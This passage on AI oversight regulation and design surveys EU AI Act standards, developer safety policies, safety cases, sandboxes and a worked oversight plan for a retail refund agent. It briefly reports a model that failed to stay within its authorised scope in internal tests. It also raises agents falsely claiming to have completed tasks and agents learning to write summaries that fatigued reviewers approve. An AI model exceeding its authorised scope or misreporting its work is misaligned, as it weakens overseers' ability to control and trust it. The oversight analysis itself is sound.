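The standards closest to this subject are still drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, was open for public comment until 7 October. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is open for comment in Germany until 11 November. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the oversight draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. The experiments on approval fatigue suggest that oversight depends heavily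 on the deployer, who decides how many cases each person reviews.

A separate draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows how a standard can match a requirement to the risk. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs are kept long enough to identify the harm and trace its source. A few weeks might be enough for an agent that corrupts a stock table, but a pattern of discrimination by a tool that rejects job applicants could take years to emerge.

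The work is late, so the standards bodies have shortened the procedure. They will skip the final vote on a draft if the public enquiry goes well, and will deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, report that this applies to six of the most delayed drafts. Companies may therefore adopt a standard with a weakness that an expert had already spotted during the enquiry.

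### Later deadlines

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them came into force a week earlier, according to the National Law Review. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices.

The delay for stand-alone systems is sixteen months. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which reproduces the Council's announcement, presents the amendment as a way to give companies legal certainty and help innovation. It makes sense to wait for the standards that explain the duties before enforcing them. But the delay also means accepting whatever harm the duties would have prevented in the meantime, most of which falls on job applicants and borrowers. Data protection and discrimination law still protect them, though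 neither was written with the kind of oversight in Article 14 in mind.

### Agents under the Act

The high-risk duties probably wouldn't apply to the parts company's agent, even if the company did business in the EU. Nannini and colleagues classify agents by what they do. An agent that handles invoices or refunds becomes high-risk if it also helps decide who gets credit, and an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The Act's categories are based on effects on people's safety and rights, so an agent could bankrupt a small firm without being high-risk.

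*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries, a fairly stable level of risk and an obvious division of duties between the companies involved. The paper describes experiments in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, Claude lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Staff could manipulate it over a series of conversations, so someone checking its sales one at a time might have missed the manipulation.

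Oversight is especially awkward for agents, because companies buy them so that people don't have to supervise each step. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. They also found that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

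The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including stricter ones for models that pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

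That chapter is more explicit than Article 9 about how to accept a risk. For each systemic risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then explains how it will decide whether the risk in a given tier is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate steps, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

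For example, a developer could place a model that helps a trained biologist in one tier and a model that guides a novice in the next. It might release the first with filters on dangerous questions and refuse to release the second. Each developer chooses its own tiers, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about similar models, but each has to write down its reasoning and share it with the AI Office.

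### American and Singaporean guidance

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks. It explicitly leaves them to decide their risk tolerance, which is how much risk they are ready to bear to achieve their aims. Tolerance may depend on law, industry norms and the particular use, and can change over time. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it diverts scarce effort from the worst dangers.

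It sets one limit, which is that organisations should stop developing and using a system when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. They should also document the residual risk to buyers and users. At the parts company, this might mean telling customers roughly how often the agent sends a wrong price.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and data before anyone uses it, and choosing checkpoints where a person must approve an action, such as a payment or the permanent deletion of data. It also recommends checking regularly whether human oversight is still effective, since people may come to trust an agent too much.

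The Singaporean guidance is also voluntary and sets no numerical limit on risk. But its advice is more promising than a general requirement for human approval, given the evidence on approval fatigue.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement. Others required that people be able to override the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green argued that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people can't reliably do what the policies require.

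He thought the policies could even make matters worse. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, an agency can answer that a person makes the final decision. This makes the algorithm easier to adopt without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame the person. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, provided that the judges received written warnings about its limits and the score didn't determine the sentence. The warnings addressed a legal objection but gave judges no way to tell which scores were wrong.

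*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) raised a similar worry about police forces and other public services, because the draft Act barely covered overseers' own duties. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to competent people with real authority. But the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment presumably had relevant competence too, and they didn't prevent the AI's discrimination.

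A law can require proof that oversight works. This is the best reply to Green, who proposed something close to it himself. Under his plan, a government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight is effective. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before adopting the algorithm.

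Article 14 could support a similar demand, since it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could ask the provider of a credit tool to have fifty loan officers review cases with planted errors, and to report their detection rate and false alarms. If the officers caught only 15% of the errors, the provider would have to show that the risk was acceptable with almost no reliance on their review. Such a test would remove much of the false reassurance that Green describes. It would also cost money, and the provider might plant errors that are easy to find, so the regulator would need some say in the test.

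### How AI developers decide

AI developers' policies come closest to a decision about how much risk to accept, because the company that writes the policy also releases the model.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Under the new policy, the company publishes a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

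The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If less careful competitors carry on, they will soon have the same abilities, and the company that paused will have less influence over how the industry uses them. This applies the argument that people accept options rather than risks to a race between companies. Its weakness is that every competitor can use it. Three companies that would each prefer to stop could all continue because the other two haven't stopped, and end up accepting a risk that none of them would have chosen. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only if this didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and that it would announce the adjustment publicly.

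A company with a weaker commitment may still stop. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge. But it is now harder for outsiders to predict when it will stop, and they can no longer hold it to a promise if it doesn't.

Anthropic also rates risks in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It described the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers didn't intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The company deserves some credit for publishing the worse rating. But "low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or fifty times, and readers can't compare either rating with the limits for nuclear plants or aircraft. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Anthropic could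 likewise define its ratings with rough ranges, even if its estimates are too uncertain for a precise figure.

OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development. An internal group of experts advises the company's leaders, who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

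On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the full capabilities. OpenAI therefore treated the capability as a hazard and judged the risk acceptable after restricting who could use it. Capability thresholds are meant to work this way, but the decision depends heavily on whether the refusals and access limits hold, and a hospital whose computers might be attacked has no say in it.

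At the end of the month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decisions may have differed because restricting access protects against dangerous users but does little to stop a model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. The reports don't include how often the model went out of scope or how often would have been acceptable, so other companies can't use the decision as a precedent.

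### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI made a proposal on safety cases in September 2026, but Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe, which is more demanding than checking it against a list of rules written for platforms in general.

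*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument an AI developer could make to show that a system is safe. An inability argument holds that the system can't cause harm, even if it tries. A control argument holds that outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, would prevent harm. If the system could get past those measures, the developer can argue that it is trustworthy and won't misuse its abilities. The fourth kind relies on the judgement of other AI systems that people already have reason to trust.

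At the parts company, the strongest argument about the price list is inability, because the agent can't reach the file and so can't email it. For payments, the managers would use a control argument based on the spending cap and the clerk. They would need evidence for each part, including the clerk's measured detection rate. If they only assumed she would notice forged invoices, a good reviewer would find the gap.

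Safety cases can fail badly when nobody looks for gaps in them. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod that had recently received a safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Nancy Leveson has argued that people asked to prove a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they would learn more by trying to show that it isn't.

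An AI developer approaching a release date faces the same temptation. Independent reviewers could help if they have enough access to challenge the evidence and if the company can't release the model over their objections. If reviewers lack that power, a safety case may still improve the company's thinking, but it gives the public little more assurance than a system card does.

### Regulatory sandboxes

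A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't face administrative fines for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authority can stop the test if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce.

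A regulatory sandbox lets a company and the regulator work out what an undefined word such as "acceptable" means for one real system. A recruitment firm could try its software on a few hundred applications, with experienced staff judging the same ones, and change the oversight arrangements before thousands of people depend on them. Other companies can benefit if the authority publishes what it learned. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, for example, has issued guides developed from the country's pilot sandbox, including the *Human oversight guideline*, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. The July 2026 amendment also postponed the deadline for EU countries to set up their sandboxes, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

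The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli and colleagues studied the sandbox that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Firms that entered it raised about 15% more capital afterwards than comparable firms that didn't, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The regulator chose which firms to admit, and investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality, so the figures don't show that supervised testing itself improved the products. The figures also don't measure harm to customers, and a sandbox could help firms raise money without making their products safer.

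### Changes approved in advance

AI systems change often, and a regulator that has to approve each new version can delay improvements, including safety fixes. To reduce this delay, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do so in 2022, and the agency issued detailed guidance for AI software in December 2024.

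The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes each intended change, how it will be tested and what result the new version has to achieve, and it assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that looks for lung tumours in scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of cases and raises no more false alarms. If a version passes, the company can release it without a new application. The plan doesn't cover versions that fail or uses that the FDA never considered, such as looking for heart disease.

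The AI Act similarly treats a change as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment, only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment. This rule works much better for scheduled retraining than for an agent whose behavior changes because of the emails it reads, since providers can't plan for changes they can't describe.

These plans are too new for good evidence on how they affect patients' safety, but a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Lee and colleagues offers an indirect clue. Of the 950 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices it covered, manufacturers had recalled 60, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many faults therefore appear soon after release, when a quick correction helps most. But a plan that allows quick corrections could also let a manufacturer introduce new faults quickly, so the plan's tests have to be able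 to detect them.

There is better evidence on relaxing approval rules in general. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2023), the economist Parker Rogers compared types of medical device that the FDA had moved to lighter rules with types that it hadn't. Innovation increased in the types that were moved, especially among small and inexperienced firms, while deaths and serious injuries from defective devices didn't measurably rise. For some types they fell, perhaps because firms that could no longer point to the FDA's approval worried more about being sued. But the FDA mostly chose to move types that it already understood well after years of use. AI agents have no such record, and someone harmed by an agent's action may find it harder to prove who was at fault than a patient with a broken implant would.

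## Design frameworks and a worked design

Laws can require effective oversight, but someone still has to decide what each person reviews, what they see on the screen and when they may stop the system. Recent design studies offer methods for making these decisions, but none measured whether its methods reduce harm.

### A template tried on four systems

Gaube and colleagues turned their account of oversight into a template that companies can fill in. The first part covers the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation. The next covers the same kinds of information about oversight: its goals, tools, staff and rules. The last part covers how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene. Companies complete the oversight parts separately for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers, and can skip whatever doesn't apply.

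Small teams of co-authors with relevant expertise tried the template on four systems. In the hiring example, software transcribes applicants' video interviews and scores their fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound can cause transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. Filling in the template exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, because two people were officially overseers and each might leave a problem to the other.

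The completed template doesn't entirely solve this, because it lets both a technician and a compliance officer switch off the scoring at their own discretion. A clearer design would name one person who has to switch it off when, say, the error rate for any group of applicants passes 15%.

The other examples raised different problems. Air traffic controllers can't stop aircraft in mid-air while they investigate a fault, so many organisations keep a basic backup system that can bring every aircraft down safely. The patient is the main overseer of an automated insulin pump but may be asleep while it adjusts her dose, so the design relies on alarms, which people can learn to ignore. In radiology, hospitals may send overnight scans to outside firms that use different AI tools, so a hospital that studies only its own tool's errors could miss those made by the firms' tools.

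These trials show that people can use the template and that it can reveal a problem. Nobody tested whether it reduces harm by putting the completed designs into practice and comparing the results with ordinary oversight. The people who tried the template had helped to write the paper, and a busy hospital manager might find it less useful.

### What reviewers do with the job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They worked in four groups of three and had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Afterwards they designed, on paper, a better screen for the job.

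Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon realised they couldn't finish, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. They then looked for a smaller set of answers that mattered more, such as those with full marks or no marks, or those from students who had narrowly failed. Some simply preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

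That last habit is a good reason not to let overseers choose all the cases they review. But Faas and colleagues also suggest giving overseers some freedom over how they work, because this makes the job more satisfying. As one compromise, software could select the cases a reviewer must read, and she could have some time left to look into anything else that seems odd.

Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual tests because it encouraged people to mark everything again. One also added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues. The board was meant as fun, but a similar page could help reviewers at a shop warn each other about new frauds. The study didn't test whether any of these designs helped people find more errors.

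### Interventions short of a shutdown

An overseer who can only shut a system down may hesitate, because stopping and restarting it is expensive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that people should also be able to change what a system does for a limited time or in a single case, after which it returns to normal.

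The automatic brake in a lorry, for example, can activate unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers therefore switch it off, and they occasionally forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it briefly would avoid this.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by mental effort. At the lowest level, a driver pauses automatic parking while children pass. At higher levels, people take over the controls, alter a rule for one case, experiment with the system or change how it will behave for a future period. At the highest level, they manage the side effects of an intervention on several connected processes. The levels come from a theory of how people plan their actions, and no experiment has tested whether effort rises in this order.

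Automatic resumption suits the lorry's brake because the lorry is more dangerous without it. An agent that pays refunds should stay paused until a person restarts it, because it can't pay a fraudster while it is paused.

### Keeping reviewers alert and recording the design

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* groups its proposals into six kinds:

- friction that makes people think before they approve something
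- careful selection of the decisions that reach them
- measurement of how well they review
- training and practice
- limits on workload
- roles that reward good oversight

For example, a company could check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, an idea the paper introduces but doesn't test. Scheduled breaks and planted errors work even when a reviewer doesn't notice she is tired.

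Measuring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and it can backfire. If managers reward reviewers for spending three minutes on each case, some will leave the case open for three minutes without reading it.

Manheim and Homewood provide a short form for documenting each method of oversight or control. The form records the method's name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, what people do, the conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. They argue that a company must also explain why its methods are sufficient for the risk, rather than simply state that there is a human in the loop.

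### A worked design: hazards and limits

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to handle refunds and account changes, about 2,000 actions a day. All figures in this example are invented.

The retailer begins with a month-long trial in which the agent proposes actions and staff carry them out. Staff record the agent's mistakes, and managers plant fake requests to see how many the reviewers catch. The retailer also repeats some requests, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. An agent that gets a request right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row.

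The managers set a limit for each of the main hazards before they see the results:

| Hazard | Who mainly bears the harm | Average harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong newsletter or name settings | Customer | £1 | 150 a month |
| Refund of up to £50 that isn't owed | Retailer | £20 | 375 a month |
| Parcel sent to the wrong address | Customer | £100 | 20 a month |
| Refund of £50 to £500 that isn't owed | Retailer | £150 | 30 a month |
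| Impostor takes over an account | Customer | £1,000 | 1 a month |

The limit for small refunds comes from a comparison with staff, who used to pay 1 in 80 wrongly. At 1,000 small refunds a day, that is 375 wrong payments a month. The limit for account takeovers is much stricter because customers bear the harm and had no say in the decision. The £1,000 is a crude allowance for stolen money, lost time and distress.

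If every hazard reached its limit, the total harm would be £15,150 a month, or about 25p per action. The managers have to be willing to accept that total as well as the separate limits.

### Narrowing permissions

Some hazards are better dealt with by removing the agent's power to cause them. The agent might reveal a customer's home address to a stalker, which could lead to a death. The retailer therefore lets the agent enter a new address but never read an existing one. The agent might also refuse a refund that a customer is owed, so it can grant refund requests but not reject them, and customer service staff decide any it wouldn't grant.

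The agent can send refunds of up to £500, and only to the card that paid for the order. After three refunds below £50 to the same customer in a year, staff handle any further refunds. This makes it harder for a fraudster to make repeated small claims.

Finally, a circuit breaker limits the agent to 150 small refunds an hour, worth at most £7,500 in total, and alerts staff when the agent reaches the cap. The busiest hour normally has about 100 small refunds.

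### Sorting the remaining actions

The retailer sorts what is left by severity and by how easily someone can undo it:

| Average harm | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| £50 or less | Automatic execution: newsletter and name settings | Sampling: refunds of up to £50 |
| More than £50 | Monitoring: delivery address changes | Prior approval: larger refunds and changes of login email |

Nobody routinely reads the newsletter settings. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses need no oversight, if the company says so openly and explains why. The reason here is that customers can correct a mistake themselves in a minute.

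Delivery changes take effect at once, but a filter flags about 30 of the 300 made each day for review. A reviewer can reverse a flagged change until the warehouse packs the parcel. Larger refunds and login changes wait for approval because the retailer may never get the money or the account back.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) suggest a rule of thumb they call justified delegation. Under this rule, a company should later widen an agent's powers only where evidence supports the company's ability to trace the agent's actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover safely and keep people suitably in control.

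### Reviewers and workload

The plan requires seven hours of review a day:

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve larger refunds | 80 | 3 | 4 |
| Approve changes of login email | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Check flagged delivery changes | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Read a random sample of small refunds | 60 | 1 | 1 |

Two experienced customer service staff share this work. Each approves about 50 requests a day, in two sessions of 25, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. They spend the rest of the day dealing with customers directly, which keeps them in practice and leaves some spare time for when requests arrive together.

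The reviewers don't report to the manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds. Each class of action also has one named owner, so two people can't each assume the other is handling a problem.

The approval screen shows the order, the delivery record and the customer's previous refunds, taken directly from the retailer's database, with the agent's summary underneath. A reviewer who saw only the summary could check only whether it was plausible, and a plausible summary can accompany a wrong refund.

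For larger refunds, the completed form from Manheim and Homewood might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Approval of refunds from £50 to £500 |
| Timing and type | Before payment; human control |
| Risk addressed | Refunds that aren't owed |
| Human involvement | One reviewer reads each request |
| Conditions | No more than 25 approvals in a session; order records are available |
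| Ways it can fail | Fatigue; convincing forged photographs; fraudsters who ask for £49 |
| Review | Planted requests every day; full review every three months |

### Residual risk against the limits

The trial gives the managers enough information to estimate how many harmful actions will get through in a 30-day month:

| Class | Actions a day | Harmful actions a month | Share that reviewers stop | Harmful actions that get through | Limit |
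|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter and name settings | 600 | 90 | 0% | 90 | 150 |
| Refunds up to £50 | 1,000 | 300 | 0% | 300 | 375 |
| Delivery changes | 300 | 30 | 54% | 14 | 20 |
| Larger refunds | 80 | 60 | 60% | 24 | 30 |
| Changes of login email | 20 | 6 | 30% | 4.2 | 1 |

The 54% for delivery changes is the product of three rates. The filter flags 80% of the harmful changes, reviewers recognise 75% of those as harmful, and they reverse in time 90% of the ones they recognise.

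Sampling small refunds after payment can show whether the error rate is rising, but it can't prevent the losses. Reading every small refund before payment would cost 30p per refund, with reviewers paid £18 an hour, and would prevent an average loss of only 12p.

### The class that fails

Login email changes are at four times their limit. Impostors often know the customer's name, address and last order, so their requests look genuine. With a second reviewer, about three takeovers a month would still get through, even if the two reviewers made mistakes independently. The managers have four choices.

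They could redesign the process so that the system sends a code to the phone number already on the account before changing a login email. The roughly three customers a day who can't receive the code would instead show identification to a member of staff in a 15-minute video call. This call has to be as strict as the code, because impostors will claim to have lost their phones. If a trial shows that one impostor in ten gets past the new checks, there would be 0.6 takeovers a month, which is within the limit. The calls would take 45 minutes a day and replace an hour of approvals.

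They can restrict the agent to accounts with no stored card or credit, perhaps a quarter of the total. Takeovers through the agent would fall to about one a month if impostors targeted all accounts equally. But staff would handle the other requests, and the same impostors could fool the staff, so the agent's record would improve without much benefit to customers.

The managers can accept the risk and record their reasons. If staff working without the agent let through five takeovers a month, the managers could argue that 4.2 is an improvement. That argument would be reasonable if nothing better were available, but it is a poor one when a cheap redesign would prevent most of the harm, especially since the customers bear that harm.

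Or they can choose not to use the agent for login changes at all. These are only 1% of its work, so the retailer would lose little. The managers choose the redesign and keep this option as a fallback in case the new checks work less well than expected.

### Approving everything or nothing

The table compares the redesigned plan with two extremes. All three options use the same permissions and the same checks on login changes. If people had to approve every action, they might still catch 60% of the other harmful actions, or fatigue might reduce this to 20%. The table assumes that reviewers wrongly stop 5% of the harmless requests they check before completion.

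| | Approve nothing | Chosen design | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm a month | £18,700 | £11,700 | £7,800 to £15,100 |
| Staff time a day | 45 minutes | 6¾ hours | 37 hours |
| Staff cost a month | £400 | £3,600 | £20,100 |
| Requests that wait for a person each day | 3 | 83 | 2,000 |
| Genuine requests wrongly stopped a month | Almost none | 160 | Up to 3,000 |
| Harm plus staff cost a month | £19,100 | £15,300 | £28,000 to £35,200 |

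Even if reviewers didn't get tired, having them approve every action would prevent only about £3,800 more harm than the chosen design and cost £16,500 more in staff time. The extra cost is more than four times the extra benefit, so an ALARP-style rule with a disproportion factor of 3 wouldn't require the retailer to do it. Customers would also have to wait for someone to approve a change to their newsletter settings.

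The design's advantage over having no approvals is smaller and depends heavily on how many bad refunds the reviewers catch. Approving larger refunds costs £2,160 a month in staff time, which pays for itself only if the reviewers catch at least 24% of the bad ones. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the approvals would cost more than they saved. About 52 bad refunds a month would also get through, which is over the limit of 30, so the managers would have to redesign this class too.

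### Keeping the design working

The managers plant two fake refund requests a day among the 80 real ones, which adds six minutes of reading. At a detection rate of 60%, reviewers should catch about 36 of the 60 fakes in a month. That result would be consistent with a true rate from 47% to 71%, so it wouldn't be enough to show that the reviewers meet the required minimum of 50%. After three months at the same rate, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%, and the managers could be reasonably confident that the reviewers meet the minimum.

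*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests giving reviewers who miss fakes a break, a different task or retraining. It also proposes testing the agent with impossible tasks. The retailer could ask the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist and see whether it reports the problem or claims to have refunded it.

The managers agree in advance on when to change the agent's powers:

| What happens | Response |
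|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 30 of the 60 fakes in a month | Lower the agent's maximum refund from £500 to £200 |
| Impostors take over three accounts in a month | Suspend changes of login email |
| The supplier replaces the model | Repeat the trial before restoring the agent's powers |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 larger refunds are harmful for three months | Move refunds of £50 to £100 from approval to sampling |

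Chance will trigger some of these responses. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 60% would catch fewer than 30 fakes in about one month out of twenty. The retailer can accept that, because a temporary £200 maximum takes up only some staff time.

Approval for larger refunds can be relaxed when a review costs more than the loss it prevents. Each review takes three minutes of a reviewer's time, which costs 90p. If 1 in 100 larger refunds is harmful, a review prevents 90p of loss on average, so the threshold is a rate of 1 in 100. The measured rate has to include harmful refunds that reviewers stopped and an estimate of those they missed.

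The retailer also shouldn't train the agent on unchecked approvals from reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that tired people may approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, and that an agent trained on those approvals could learn to write that way.

Every month, the owner of each class checks whether the agent sends some groups of customers to the slower staff queue more often than others, and which actions reviewers keep correcting. Herrmann treats repeated interventions of the same kind as a sign that the system itself needs changing.

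Either reviewer can pause any class of action without asking a manager, and customers' requests then go to staff. Managers don't count pauses against the reviewer, even when nothing turns out to be wrong. The owner has to investigate within 30 minutes, and only the owner can restart the agent, after writing down why it is safe. At night, when no reviewer is working, approvals wait until morning, and an on-call manager has the same power to pause actions that don't need approval. Once a month, somebody presses the pause button without warning and checks that the refunds stop.
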